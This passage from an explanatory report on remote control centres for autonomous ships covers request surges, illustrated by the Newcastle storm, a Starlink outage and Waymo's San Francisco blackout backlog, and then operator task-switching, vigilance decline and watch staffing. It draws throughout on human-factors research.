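ships in time, where the brackets mean rounding down. With five operators and 20-minute requests, that is ten ships if each can wait 30 minutes, but only five if each can wait ten. In the latter case, the safe ratio is one ship per operator, however quiet the rest of the year is. For all thirty ships to be safe after a software fault, each would have to be able to wait 100 minutes.

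### Surges at sea

Remote operation of cargo ships is too new to have much record of such events, but a storm off Newcastle, Australia, shows how quickly they can develop. On the evening of 7 June 2007, 57 ships were anchored off the port. They had crews, and the port's traffic centre could only advise them, so the centre's work was lighter than a ROC's would be. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Independent investigation into the grounding of the Panamanian registered bulk carrier* (2008) found that seven ships put to sea that evening and one went into port. The first of the remaining 49 began to drag its anchor at midnight.

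By 05:00, the seas were eight metres high and 41 ships were still at anchor. By 07:48, 11 remained, so a ship had left about every six minutes. If each departure had needed 20 minutes of a remote operator's time, the work would have kept nearly four operators busy without a break.

The bulk carrier *Pasha Bulker* was one of the last to leave. It began to drag its anchor at 06:25 and ran aground at 09:51, which left almost three and a half hours to act. The port did not activate its incident control system until 08:30. The traffic centre offered help at 09:27, but the master declined, then asked for it five minutes before the ship ran aground. Masters of several ships had expected the centre to tell them when to leave, but the Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the centre asked four ships to leave only shortly before the grounding, when conditions were extreme.

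The centre also spent time on calls that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau found unnecessary. It asked three ships that were struggling to clear the coast, including *Pasha Bulker*, to leave a restricted area off the port entrance, although no traffic was using the entrance. The Bureau concluded that these calls may have worsened the masters' decisions.

Equipment failures weren't independent either. At 13:30, four other ships had still not cleared the coast, and on three of them the windlass, which raises the anchor, had failed as they tried to leave. A planner who treated windlass failures as separate, rare events would not expect three in one morning. The master of one of the three, *Betis*, had the cable cut and put to sea. An operator ashore couldn't do that unless the ship had a remote release.

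A lost link causes a different kind of surge, because the work comes when the link returns. In August 2025, a global outage of the Starlink satellite network cut off about two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats off California for almost an hour, according to MarineLink's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report. Extra operators could not have helped during the outage, since they could not have reached the boats either. If thirty ships each need a five-minute check after an outage of that length, five operators take half an hour to check them all, and the last ships go unsupervised for almost an hour and a half.

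A surge can also overload the link. In Navy tests that April, controlling several boats and aircraft at once used so much data that Starlink struggled to provide a solid connection. Cargo ships are usually much further apart than boats in a test, so they are less likely to compete for the same capacity, except perhaps near a port.

### The San Francisco power cut

The best-documented surge in remote assistance happened on land. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog.

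Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. Some signals failed as early as noon without causing notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer during the outage, and more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself.

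The 1,593 stops include cars stuck in ordinary traffic, so the backlog didn't cause all of them. In its summary of a city hearing, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled taxis. That is more than Waymo had in the area, so SFCTA probably mistook stops for cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, that one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and that others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

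This problem could not have been predicted from the average ratio of cars to remote workers. According to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, Waymo told the hearing that about 70 people are on duty at any time for its whole fleet. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout, so each person served roughly 36, apparently without much difficulty on an ordinary day. That ratio should not be applied to ships, because confirming that a junction is clear is probably much quicker than dealing with an engine failure.

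CBS News also reports that the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed, whereas Waymo, in its filing, attributes the problem to the volume of requests. The difference matters because more staff would shorten a queue but could not restore a connection. Waymo's account is more detailed and explains why the trouble began hours after the first signals failed, although the company has an interest in how people see the event.

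Waymo told the hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on the telephone line for emergency services, and in one case the city waited almost an hour for a response. A timeline in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) shows that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car that was blocking a fire engine. Similarly, a coastguard might be unable to reach a ROC because every operator is talking to a ship. The power cut had also affected Waymo's own buildings, so the company was calling cars back from about 3 p.m. A storm that disables ships near the coast could also cut power to the centre that supervises them.

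Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and said they had worked during smaller outages. A shipping company could repeat this mistake by requiring an operator to approve every change of route in fog. The rule adds little work with three ships, but one fog bank could fill the queue with thirty.

### Reducing the wait

Triage means helping ships in order of time to danger instead of the order in which they called. Suppose that one operator gets four requests within a few seconds, each of which will take 20 minutes:

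| Ship | Problem | Help must start within | Start in order of call | Start in order of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Engine warning | 90 min | 0 min | 40 min |
| B | Drifting far from land | 300 min | 20 min | 60 min |
| C | Close encounter | 10 min | 40 min (too late) | 0 min |
| D | Dragging anchor | 45 min | 60 min (too late) | 20 min |

Sorting by danger saves two ships, but it doesn't increase how many the operator can help at once. If A also had a close encounter, the operator could not reach both A and C in time. Sorting also takes time. If the most urgent ship needs help within ten minutes, an operator who spends a minute assessing each of ten ships has no time left to help it. The countdown on Porathe's proposed alarm screen could automatically show how much time each ship has, but only for dangers that the automation recognises.

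The time before a ship is in danger can also change. At 07:48, *Pasha Bulker* was under way and heading away from the coast, so a centre might have ranked it last. A badly controlled turn at 09:06 left it 45 minutes from grounding. A centre also can't always rank ships separately. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some of the taxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so someone might have to free a particular car first. Similarly, a ship stopped in a narrow channel may need help first if it is blocking a more urgent one.

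Spare operators shorten the queue. Missy Cummings, one of the researchers behind the fan-out formula with waiting time, wants the US government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). But eliminating the wait takes many people. In the example with ten ships, going from five operators to nine still leaves one ship waiting 20 minutes. A tenth operator would eliminate the delay, but ten operators for thirty ships would mean three ships each.

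Keeping the extra people on call is cheaper but slower. Rødseth and colleagues allowed 20 minutes for a sleeping crew member to respond. Someone who has to drive to a ROC would take longer, so on-call staff would miss the most urgent requests. There is little research on how many people to keep in reserve. Rizvanolli and John, who propose a way to estimate crew demand on ships and in shore centres, found few studies, most about specific tasks such as mooring.

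Staggering departures prevents the peaks in workload that a company's own schedule causes. If two ships leave an hour apart and both sail at 12 knots, they reach the same strait an hour apart, and the operator can deal with them in turn. Porathe suggests planning each operator's shift to mix port entrances and narrow waters with ocean passages. With that mix, a sudden fog bank in a strait also affects only one or two of the operator's ships. However, tides and berth times tend to bring ships together again, and a storm several hundred miles wide will hit ships that left a day apart.

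A company can also use the calculation of $k_{\max}$ above to limit how many ships it exposes to a single cause. It could keep some ships out of a storm's path, divide the fleet between two satellite networks, or update the software on three ships and wait a week before updating the rest. Experience at Newcastle offers some support for this approach. Systems that allocated capacity in the coal supply chain had previously shortened the queue of ships for commercial reasons, and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau considered a shorter queue safer. However, some common causes are hard to see. Two satellite services may depend on the same ground station, and ships with different equipment may run the same faulty code. Holding ships back also costs money, even when the storm misses.

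It may be easier to reduce the number of requests. Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark traffic signals rise suddenly, and it can mark a blackout area so that cars there send fewer requests. Ships could similarly receive one approval for a whole area of fog. But this removes the human check when conditions are most unusual, and it works only for problems someone anticipated. Waymo's changes also did not end the trouble with its cars in San Francisco. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) describes gridlock involving them on the Fourth of July, though a backlog of requests may not have been the cause.

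Another possibility is to tell the ship how long it will have to wait. Porathe proposes "operator readiness levels", which would let the automation adapt to the response time it can expect. A ship four nautical miles from a strait arrives in 20 minutes at 12 knots, but in 40 minutes at six. Slowing down at once could therefore give the ship enough time to wait for the operator in the ten-ship example. This can't help a ship without power, and a slow ship may be difficult to steer in heavy seas.

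### The data to collect

Companies could settle much of this by logging every request with its cause, when the ship sent it, and when an operator started and finished handling it. They would also need to estimate how long the ship could safely have waited. Anyone with these records could then calculate how often requests overlap, how long ships wait, and how many responses would have come too late with a different number of operators.

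To test for shared causes, the company can count the requests in each 20-minute period and divide the variance of the counts by their mean. Independent requests give a ratio of about 1. But a monthly surge of ten extra requests, which accounted for nearly all the waiting in the earlier example, raises the ratio only to about 1.1. The company should therefore also report each of its largest surges, with the number of ships involved and the longest wait.

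Rare surges take years to measure. By the formula used for single requests, a year without a surge is still compatible with an average of up to three a year, and it takes three years without one to rule out an average of more than one a year. Pooling records from several companies would help. A company could also replay past storms and satellite outages against its planned voyages and count how many ships each would have affected.

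Outsiders can do none of this if companies withhold the figures. In January 2026, Waymo declined to tell regulators how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number of stops three weeks later, but at the March hearing, according to SFCTA, it still would not say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. For ships, a count of requests for help without their durations would not show whether help arrived in time.

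## Moving attention from one ship to another

When operators switch ships, they have to put one ship out of mind, work out what is happening on another, and later return to the first. The queue calculations leave this out and treat an operator as ready for the next ship as soon as the last request is finished. Even on a quiet watch, routine checks require several switches an hour. Each switch takes time, and the operator may confuse one ship with another.

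### One switch, step by step

Suppose an operator is tracing a cooling fault on ship B when ship E meets a fishing vessel whose movements E's automation can't predict. The operator first has to notice E's message, which may take longer than anything that follows, since unnoticed problems caused far more waiting than queues did in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment.

Next, the operator has to leave B. Finishing one more check first uses up time available for E, but an operator who stops halfway may forget which causes they have already ruled out. Leaving can also mean moving to other equipment. In interviews described in *Foundation models on the bridge*, five experts played a captain responsible for ten ferries who, if necessary, took control of one at a remote-driving station. A captain who is driving one ferry can't easily monitor the other nine.

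The operator then has to work out E's situation. What the operator remembers about E's cargo and draught from the last check is still true, but the traffic and visibility may have changed completely. At one operation centre that Man and Persson visited, engineers spent substantial time with the crew on board piecing together what had been happening, but an uncrewed ship has no crew to ask.

At this point, the operator can mistake a fact about B for one about E. If B is empty and E is fully loaded, an operator who still has B's draught in mind might turn E towards water that is too shallow for it. Man and Persson's participants worried about this carryover effect. Unlike the wrong-ship mistakes in Arholm's experiment, it can happen even if every display is linked to the selected ship, because an operator can look at E's chart while still thinking of B's draught.

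Acting may be the shortest step if E needs only a new heading, but the operator still has to keep watching until the fishing vessel is clear. After returning to B, the operator has to remember what to check next and find out whether the fault has got worse. The other four ships are also due for a check.

### Why it takes time to resume

Resumption lag is the delay between returning to an interrupted task and taking the first useful action on it. The psychologists Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton proposed an explanation in 2002, a theory called memory for goals. In this theory, a goal is an intention to do something specific, such as checking the pressure at B's second pump. Each goal in memory has a level of activation, and the most active one directs what a person does. Activation is higher for goals the person has thought about recently or often. A goal's activation decays once attention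 moves elsewhere, quickly at first and then more slowly. Rehearsing the goal during the interruption slows this decay, and a cue on the screen can help the person recall it.

Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis tested the theory in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (2008). Twelve students programmed a simulated video recorder. Every few seconds the recorder disappeared and they had to follow a moving aircraft symbol with the mouse for 3, 8 or 13 seconds. After an interruption, they took an average of 1.55 seconds to make their next correct click, about 0.6 seconds longer than the 0.95 seconds between clicks when they weren't interrupted.

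A second experiment extended the interruptions to 58 seconds. The average lag in milliseconds after an interruption of $t$ seconds closely followed

$$R = 1032 + 189 \ln t.$$

This gives 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption and 1.80 seconds after a 58-second one. The curve began to level off between 13 and 23 seconds, as the theory predicts if most of the decay happens early.

The lag also depended on the kind of interruption. In a third experiment, with 36 students, it averaged 1.32 seconds after a blank screen, 1.61 seconds after following the aircraft and 1.79 seconds after a memory task with spoken letters. The memory task also led to more wrong steps on returning, 6% compared with 1–2% for the others, presumably because it left little room for rehearsing the next step. An operator can probably keep B's pump in mind during a routine check on E, but probably not during a close encounter.

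Monk and colleagues accept that competition between goals also causes forgetting. That could make forgetting worse in a ROC, since an operator supervising six ships has more unfinished tasks to remember than one supervising two.

### From a video recorder to a ship

If the formula held for a 20-minute absence, the lag would be only 2.4 seconds, but that figure is not a sound basis for planning a ROC. Monk and colleagues draw no conclusions about interruptions longer than a minute, and their task was much easier to resume than supervising a ship, where the situation changes while the operator is away. In their task, the recorder stayed exactly as the student had left it, the computer put the cursor back in its old position, and a card beside the screen listed what to enter, so the student only had to remember which button came next.

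The direction of the effects probably carries over to ships, so longer and harder interruptions should make it slower to resume work on a ship, and good cues should make it faster. The size of the delay has to be estimated from other sources. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover Preliminary Results* cites studies that suggest 20 seconds or more for taking over from automation, assuming that the person is already in the control room. Rødseth and colleagues' rough estimate for someone busy with another task was a minute. Even 20 seconds is more than 30 times the 0.6-second delay that each interruption caused the students.

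There seem to be no published measurements of how long operators take to switch between remotely supervised ships. Veitch and colleagues compared people supervising one ship with people supervising three, which shows the combined effect of watching more ships but not the effect of each switch. Man and Persson's participants described frequent switching as demanding, but interviews can't measure how long a switch takes.

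The closest measurements come from a simulated game of capture the flag, in which people supervised four or eight semi-autonomous robots. They took longer to act when they changed to a different kind of task than when they repeated the same kind. Having eight robots instead of four did not affect this delay, but a higher level of automation increased it. If the same is true of ships, more automation would mean fewer switches but a slower start after each one. The comparison is loose because the experiment measured switches between tasks rather than between robots.

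A ROC trial could directly measure the effect of switching ships by recording how long an operator takes to deal correctly with an event on a ship, first after watching that ship and then after working on another. It should also record where the operator looks. In *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*, Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues recorded where 56 people looked as they divided their time between a robotic arm and a spacecraft's environmental controls. In one stage, a decision aid failed without warning.

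### Looking without seeing

Attentional tunnelling, the narrow focus on one ship that appeared in the simulator experiments, can stop an operator from switching to another. An operator may also look at the second ship and still miss the problem. In change blindness, the operator looks at a ship but doesn't notice that something has changed. In inattentional blindness, the operator doesn't perceive something unexpected in plain view because their attention is on another task.

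In *Gorillas in our midst*, the best-known demonstration of inattentional blindness, Simons and Chabris (1999) asked people to count the passes in a video of a ball game. Many failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through it.

Veitch and Alsos (2023), in *Gorillas on a boat*, tested the same idea in a simulator with 32 people supervising autonomous ferries. One of the passengers was a gorilla. Sixteen participants didn't report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. Navigators did no better than gamers, and it made no difference whether people had been watching for five minutes or 30. People supervising three vessels were more likely to miss the gorilla than those supervising one. If half the participants had three vessels and the correlation was significant at the usual 5% level, at least 11 of the 16 supervising three must have missed it,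 compared with no more than five of the 16 supervising one.

With 32 people, the true share who would miss the gorilla could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The sample size and the three conditions match the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, so the two papers probably describe the same sessions. Their findings are better read as two results from one group of people than as independent evidence of the risks of a third ship.

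People experienced at a task can also miss what they aren't looking for. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small abnormalities, and 83% missed a gorilla 48 times the size of the average abnormality. Most of those who missed it had looked at the spot where it was. The gorilla was irrelevant to their task, just as a gorilla on a ferry is irrelevant to navigation, and an operator who ignores one may be concentrating properly. Neither experiment therefore shows how often an expert would miss something that matters, such as smoke on deck.

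Wallisch, Mackey and colleagues (2023), in *The visible gorilla*, challenged the general claim. In three experiments with 4,493 people in total, they found that observers do notice unexpected objects that move fast. This finding offers little reassurance about someone watching a sea chart, where ships move slowly. At three centimetres to the nautical mile, a ship at 12 knots moves six millimetres a minute on the screen. Emma Young, writing for the British Psychological Society in December 2024, describes another challenge, from Makaela Nartker and colleagues. Their five studies with about 25,000 people suggest that those who report seeing nothing have still perceived some of what was there. But operators who don't know they have seen something are unlikely to act on it.

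These results weaken the case for using eye tracking in a ROC to warn operators about ships they haven't looked at recently. Such a warning would not have caught 12 people in the ferry experiment who missed the gorilla. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025), an on-road study of displays for drivers, notes that people are more likely to notice the unexpected when their main task seems easy. Reducing operators' workload may therefore help more than checking where they look.

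Change blindness depends partly on the display. In *Advancing maritime technology* (2024), 16 marine engineers monitored a simulated engine room with two displays. One showed all the readings, while the other put the less important ones behind a click. Each run lasted nine and a half minutes and contained two faults of two minutes each. Although every fault affected at least one reading visible on both displays, the engineers noticed two of the four kinds of fault sooner, and identified them more often, when all the readings were visible.

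The researchers warn that hiding readings behind clicks can cause attentional tunnelling and extra mental work. They also report more change blindness with the hidden readings in one pair of runs, but the test statistic doesn't match its p-value, so the results for fault detection are more reliable. Each engineer had only one ship. MUNIN's dashboards and TNO's progressive disclosure also hide detail. Some hiding is unavoidable with six ships, but the display should probably show much more of a ship once the operator selects it.

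### Helping the operator pick up the thread

Leaving a marker before switching has fairly direct experimental support. In 2006, Hodgetts and Jones interrupted people solving simple puzzles. Those who could prepare before the interruption lost less time on returning, because they could link their next move to a visual cue. Changing the cue during the interruption made it harder to resume. At sea, the traffic picture will nearly always have changed by the time the operator returns, so a marker should record what the operator meant to do, such as "check second pump next", instead of a snapshot of the chart.

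The pause before switching ships can be short. Morgan, Patrick and Tiley, in *Improving the effectiveness of an interruption lag by inducing a memory-based strategy*, gave people five seconds before each interruption to a copying task. When the information was hardest to look up, the pause helped them resume more often and carry out more steps correctly from memory. Five seconds matters little in mid-ocean, but it is a quarter of the shortest deadline in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues. An alarm could offer the pause whenever the ship's deadline allows it.

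A change summary lists what has happened on a ship since the operator last looked, so the operator doesn't have to compare the screen with what they remember. The drone experiments by Porat and colleagues offer some support for such summaries, since graphs of past readings helped operators find faults, though those operators supervised fewer drones. But a summary lists only the changes the system has detected, so it could make things worse if operators read it instead of looking at the ship.

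A replay would show how a situation developed. At 60 times normal speed, the last 20 minutes would take 20 seconds to watch. The ship that moved across the chart at six millimetres a minute would move at six millimetres a second, which might make it easier to notice, if the finding about fast objects applies to charts. This is speculative, but a simulator trial could test it cheaply by giving half the operators a replay and the other half a written summary.

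A fixed scan order limits how long any ship goes unchecked, as long as nothing interrupts it. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a concept in which one operator inspects each of six ships for about ten minutes every hour. This schedule leaves no spare time, so if reorienting adds 20 seconds per ship, a round takes 62 minutes, and a 20-minute incident extends it to 82. MUNIN's five-minute checks left half an hour for such delays.

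The evidence for regular scanning is thin. In *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, people supervised simulated vehicles for four hours. The second-best participant was distracted for almost a third of the time but switched his attention back periodically, and scored only 1% below the best. That is one person, who may have done well for other reasons. Imposing a strict order may also hurt performance. In two experiments with teams of robots, operators did worse than predicted when the system chose which robot to deal with next, possibly because people switch more easily when they choose for themselves. A list showing when the operator last checked each ship would help them check the ships regularly while still letting them choose the order.

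### Fewer ships or a colleague for incidents

A company can reduce the harm from switching by giving each operator fewer ships or by keeping a colleague free to help with incidents. Both options could cost the same. If five operators supervise thirty ships, a sixth person could either take a share of them, so that each operator has five ships instead of six, or stay free to help. The better choice depends on whether requests are short and frequent or long and rare.

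Suppose, for illustration, that each ship needs two approvals an hour and each approval takes two minutes, plus a minute for the operator to understand the ship's situation and another to return to the previous task. Switching then takes as much time as the approvals. An operator with six ships is busy for 48 minutes an hour, and one with five ships for 40. A dedicated colleague would be much less useful here, because explaining each request would take longer than answering it. Frequent short requests are therefore a reason to assign each operator fewer ships.

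Suppose instead that each operator has one 30-minute engine fault a day. The two minutes of switching hardly matter, but the other ships go without attention for half an hour. Cutting the group from six ships to five only reduces the number left unattended from five to four. If the operator can hand the fault to a colleague after a five-minute briefing, the other ships get their operator back 25 minutes sooner. The colleague would spend only two and a half hours a day on faults from all five operators.

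In an urgent incident, the operator should keep the ship involved and let a colleague watch the others, as the backup operator does at the centre that Man and Persson visited. In a close encounter with ten minutes to act, handing over that ship would take a five-minute briefing and a minute to respond, leaving only four minutes to spare. The colleague still has to understand the situation of five ships at once. If each ship takes a minute, the colleague would not get to the fifth for four minutes, unless they had already been following the fleet.

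A dedicated colleague is less useful in a storm, when several operators may need help at the same time. That person can take over only one group of ships or one long fault, so the other operators have to keep switching between ships. If storms or other problems that affect many ships at once are the main danger, using the extra person to give everyone fewer ships is safer.

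## Long quiet watches

On most ocean watches, an operator would have little reason to switch between ships except to check them. Porathe writes that a mature autonomous ship must run under automatic control 99% of the time. Taken literally, the other 1% is about 14 minutes a day per ship, or about half an hour in an eight-hour watch for an operator with six ships. For the other seven and a half hours, the operator has to watch displays on which almost nothing changes and notice anything that does.

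Long quiet watches are already a problem for officers at sea. *Behind the eyes*, an account of research at Liverpool John Moores University, classes navigational watchkeeping as a vigilance task, one that requires attention over a long period. In *Maritime malaise*, Linington (2019) reports a warning from French maritime doctors that monotonous work on automated ships may reduce attention, cause accidents and lead to more smoking and drinking. A desk ashore could be worse, since the operator can't feel the ship move or look out from its bridge.

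An alarm will usually get a bored operator's attention. Boredom is most dangerous when the automation misses something and no alarm sounds, because the operator is then the only person who could notice.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed faint echoes. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simple imitation of their work and published the results in 1948. A pointer moved around a blank clock face, one small step per second. When it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance, the observer had to press a key. Each session lasted two hours, with 12 double jumps in each half-hour, or one in every 150 movements.

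Observers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second, 27% in the third and 28% in the fourth. This decline in detecting rare events during a watch is called the vigilance decrement, and most of it had happened by the second half-hour. Bainbridge drew on Mackworth's work when she argued that even a motivated person can't watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour.

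Watching Mackworth's clock, with 24 signals an hour, was a busy task compared with supervising reliable ships. At the rate MUNIN assumed, an operator with six ships would get one unplanned request every 167 hours, about 4,000 times less often. But a double jump lasted only a moment, whereas a ship on a collision course stays on the display for minutes. Mackworth's percentages therefore can't be applied to a ROC, though the direction of the effect probably can.

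A rise in misses also has two possible causes, which need different remedies. Signal detection theory, which *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* applies to operators' trust in automation, separates them by counting false alarms as well. If $H$ is the share of real signals that a person reports and $F$ is the share of harmless events that the person wrongly reports, sensitivity is

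$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose that $H$ falls from 84% to 72% during a watch. If $F$ stays at 5%, sensitivity drops from 2.6 to 2.2, so the operator has become worse at telling danger from harmless traffic and probably needs a rest. If $F$ falls to 1%, sensitivity rises to 2.9. This operator can still tell the difference but has become reluctant to report anything, perhaps because nothing has gone wrong for weeks. Practice with realistic problems might help more than a rest.

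### Too little to do, or too much effort?

Researchers disagree about why vigilance declines. The underload explanation is that the task is too dull to hold attention, so the mind wanders. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover Preliminary Results* describes supervisors whose minds drift because the task doesn't require constant interaction. Ricciardi, Maggi and Di Nocera (2019), in *Boredom makes me ‘nervous’*, note that many studies treat boredom as the main factor, and discuss fidgeting as a way people make up for a lack of variety.

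The depletion explanation, also called resource theory, holds that watching for rare signals is hard work and uses up attention faster than the person can restore it. Joel Warm and his colleagues developed this theory, and *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) describes it as the leading account of sustained attention. One argument for it is that people often rate the workload of vigilance tasks as high, even though they appear to be doing very little.

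If underload causes the decline, an operator with more to do should stay alert for longer, but if depletion causes it, extra monitoring should make the decline steeper, and only rest or a real change of task will help. An owner who adds ships to keep operators awake is therefore assuming that underload is the cause.

Both could be partly right. Trudel, Risko and colleagues, in *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point*, define boredom as wanting to engage the mind but failing to. Operators who force themselves to keep looking at green flags could be bored and exhausted at the same time.

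### Four-hour experiments

Missy Cummings and colleagues ran one of the longest relevant experiments, the drone study *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*. Thirty people each supervised a group of simulated vehicles for four hours, on missions that needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time and paid less attention as the session went on.

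The second-best participant was often distracted but still scored almost as well as the best. The length of each distraction may matter more than the total. An operator who alternates between five minutes of distraction and five of watching would always be back within a ten-minute deadline. One who alternates between 40 minutes of reading and 40 of watching is distracted for the same share of the time, but could miss an entire close encounter.

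The best evidence on how time at the desk affects remote ship operators' fatigue comes from *Investigating the Impact of Day-Night Conditions and Time Progression on the Fatigue* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2023). Six male navigation postgraduates each controlled a simulated container ship near the Chinese port of Yantian in two four-hour sessions, one starting at 8 a.m. and the other at 7 p.m. Every 25 minutes they went to another room for five minutes of tests.

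| Average result | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness (1 to 9) | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 36 | 44 |
| Reaction to a sound (milliseconds) | 475 | 536 |
| Reaction when choosing between responses (milliseconds) | 489 | 533 |

Sleepiness rose for about an hour and a half in the morning and two hours in the evening, then levelled off. Workload showed no such trend, so a company that measured only workload would have missed the rise in sleepiness. The 61-millisecond slowing in reactions matters mainly as a sign that people were less alert, because a ship at 12 knots moves less than half a metre in that time.

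The evening session was easier than a real night watch in several ways. It ended at 11 p.m., the operator had one ship to steer, and something happened about every half-hour. The participants also got up and walked away from the desk eight times. They still became sleepier, which suggests that short breaks may not solve the problem.

Veitch and colleagues compared five and 30 minutes of monitoring and found an effect on boredom but only minor effects on performance. Half an hour is 6% of an eight-hour watch. Li's participants took longer than that to become sleepiest, and Mackworth's observers were still in their best period at that point. The result is therefore weak evidence that performance would hold up in the sixth hour of a watch. *Boredom, vigilance, and repetition during remote control room work for autonomous ships*, by Veitch and Alsos, is listed among the 2024 publications on NTNU's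 *Erik Aleksander Veitch* page. The main journal article came out the same year, and the two papers may share participants, which would matter to anyone combining their results.

### Would more ships keep operators alert?

Supporters of higher ratios can argue that an operator with three reliable ships is bored and that six or ten would provide enough work to stay alert. Trudel and colleagues' theory somewhat supports this argument, because it treats boredom as a signal that a person has moved away from an optimal level of engagement. But it is a general theory of boredom and includes no estimate of how many ships would produce that level.

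The argument fails for very reliable ships because each extra ship adds almost no events. At MUNIN's assumed rate, going from six to 12 ships would raise unplanned requests from one every 21 watches to one every ten. An operator would need to supervise 1,000 ships to get one request an hour.

If each ship needs help every ten hours on average, ten ships produce about one request an hour. But if each request takes 20 minutes, there is a 26% chance that another ship will need help while the operator is busy. The requests that keep the operator alert would therefore sometimes overlap, which is what makes a high ratio of ships to operators dangerous. The operator also can't choose when the work arrives. *The potential mental health effects of remote control* warns about workers who spend too much time on unconnected, stressful tasks with no chance to recover between them.

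More ships would also mean more routine checks, but checking 108 green flags instead of 54 is a larger vigilance task, which would make matters worse if depletion is the main problem. Planning a route around a storm is different, because the operator has to study the weather, traffic and fuel, and learns more about the ship. Extra activity can also do harm. In the drone experiment, people tended to keep themselves busier than the mission required, which helped them find and destroy targets but made the automation worse at tracking them.

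No experiment with ships has established a middle range in which operators perform best. The closest evidence is Arholm's inconclusive finding that people with three ships reacted faster on average than those with one or six. Neither his experiment nor the one by Veitch and colleagues is a fair test of the argument, because neither lasted long enough for underload to harm performance much.

A better trial would vary the number of ships and the amount of useful work separately. For example, some operators could supervise three ships and do regular planning tasks, while others monitor six ships and have no other work. If the first group noticed more of the dangers the automation missed, the company would have a reason to add work without adding ships.

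### Rotation and shorter watches

Mackworth found that observers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show the usual decline. A ROC could copy this by having two people take turns supervising the same ships. The objection is cost, since two people sharing six ships is the same staffing level as one person for every three. The resting operator could relieve operators at other desks, but would then get less rest when the centre was busy.

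A fixed interval between changes also won't suit every operator. In *Boredom, Technology, and Attention*, some students reported boredom within a minute of starting a dull activity, while others took up to 17 minutes. Standard questionnaires did not consistently predict who would get bored quickly, so they would be a poor way to select operators. The students' own estimates were more reliable, which is a reason to let operators ask for a change before one is due.

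Shortening the watch creates more handovers. Suppose, for illustration, that each one takes 15 minutes of overlap:

| Length of watch | Handovers per day | Overlap per day |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 3 | 45 minutes |
| 4 hours | 6 | 1.5 hours |
| 2 hours | 12 | 3 hours |
| 30 minutes | 48 | 12 hours |

Four-hour watches look practical, but Li's participants reached their sleepiest well before four hours. Two-hour watches would do more to limit sleepiness, though each operator would leave having only just learned how the night was developing. Alternating two people who both know the ships seems better than bringing in a new person, because the briefing can be much shorter.

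### Giving operators something useful to do

During quiet hours, operators could plan maintenance, prepare port arrivals or review the last day's alarms. Reynolds (2024), in *Breaking boredom can protect your productivity*, describes research on work in general suggesting that meaningful tasks among boring ones may help people stay productive. But an operator absorbed in a maintenance plan may be productive and still overlook a fishing vessel, so the task should concern the ships the operator is watching and be easy to interrupt.

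Radio calls are closer to the operator's actual work. Kari and colleagues found no significant change in stress when operators communicated by radio, but the study had only three participants, too few to rule out a change.

Another idea is to add fictional events to quiet watches. Airport security systems already project fictional threats onto luggage scans. Badea, de Rooij and colleagues cite this example in *Gamification for Increased Vigilance and Skill Retention* and have proposed something similar for air traffic control. Their 2025 paper, *Gamification in Automated Air Traffic Control*, examines fictional aircraft as a way to increase vigilance. A ROC could show a fictional vessel on a collision course and record whether the operator noticed it. This would give the operator practice and the company a measure of vigilance on real watches, which is otherwise very hard to get.

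The main danger is that an operator may mistake a real ship for a fictional one. With one fictional problem an hour and one real problem every 167 hours, fewer than 1% of problems would be real. The system would have to reveal each fiction as soon as the operator responded, block any command from reaching the real ship, and stop the exercise when a real request arrived. Operators would also be less likely to assume that every problem was a test if the rate were lower, perhaps one or two per watch.

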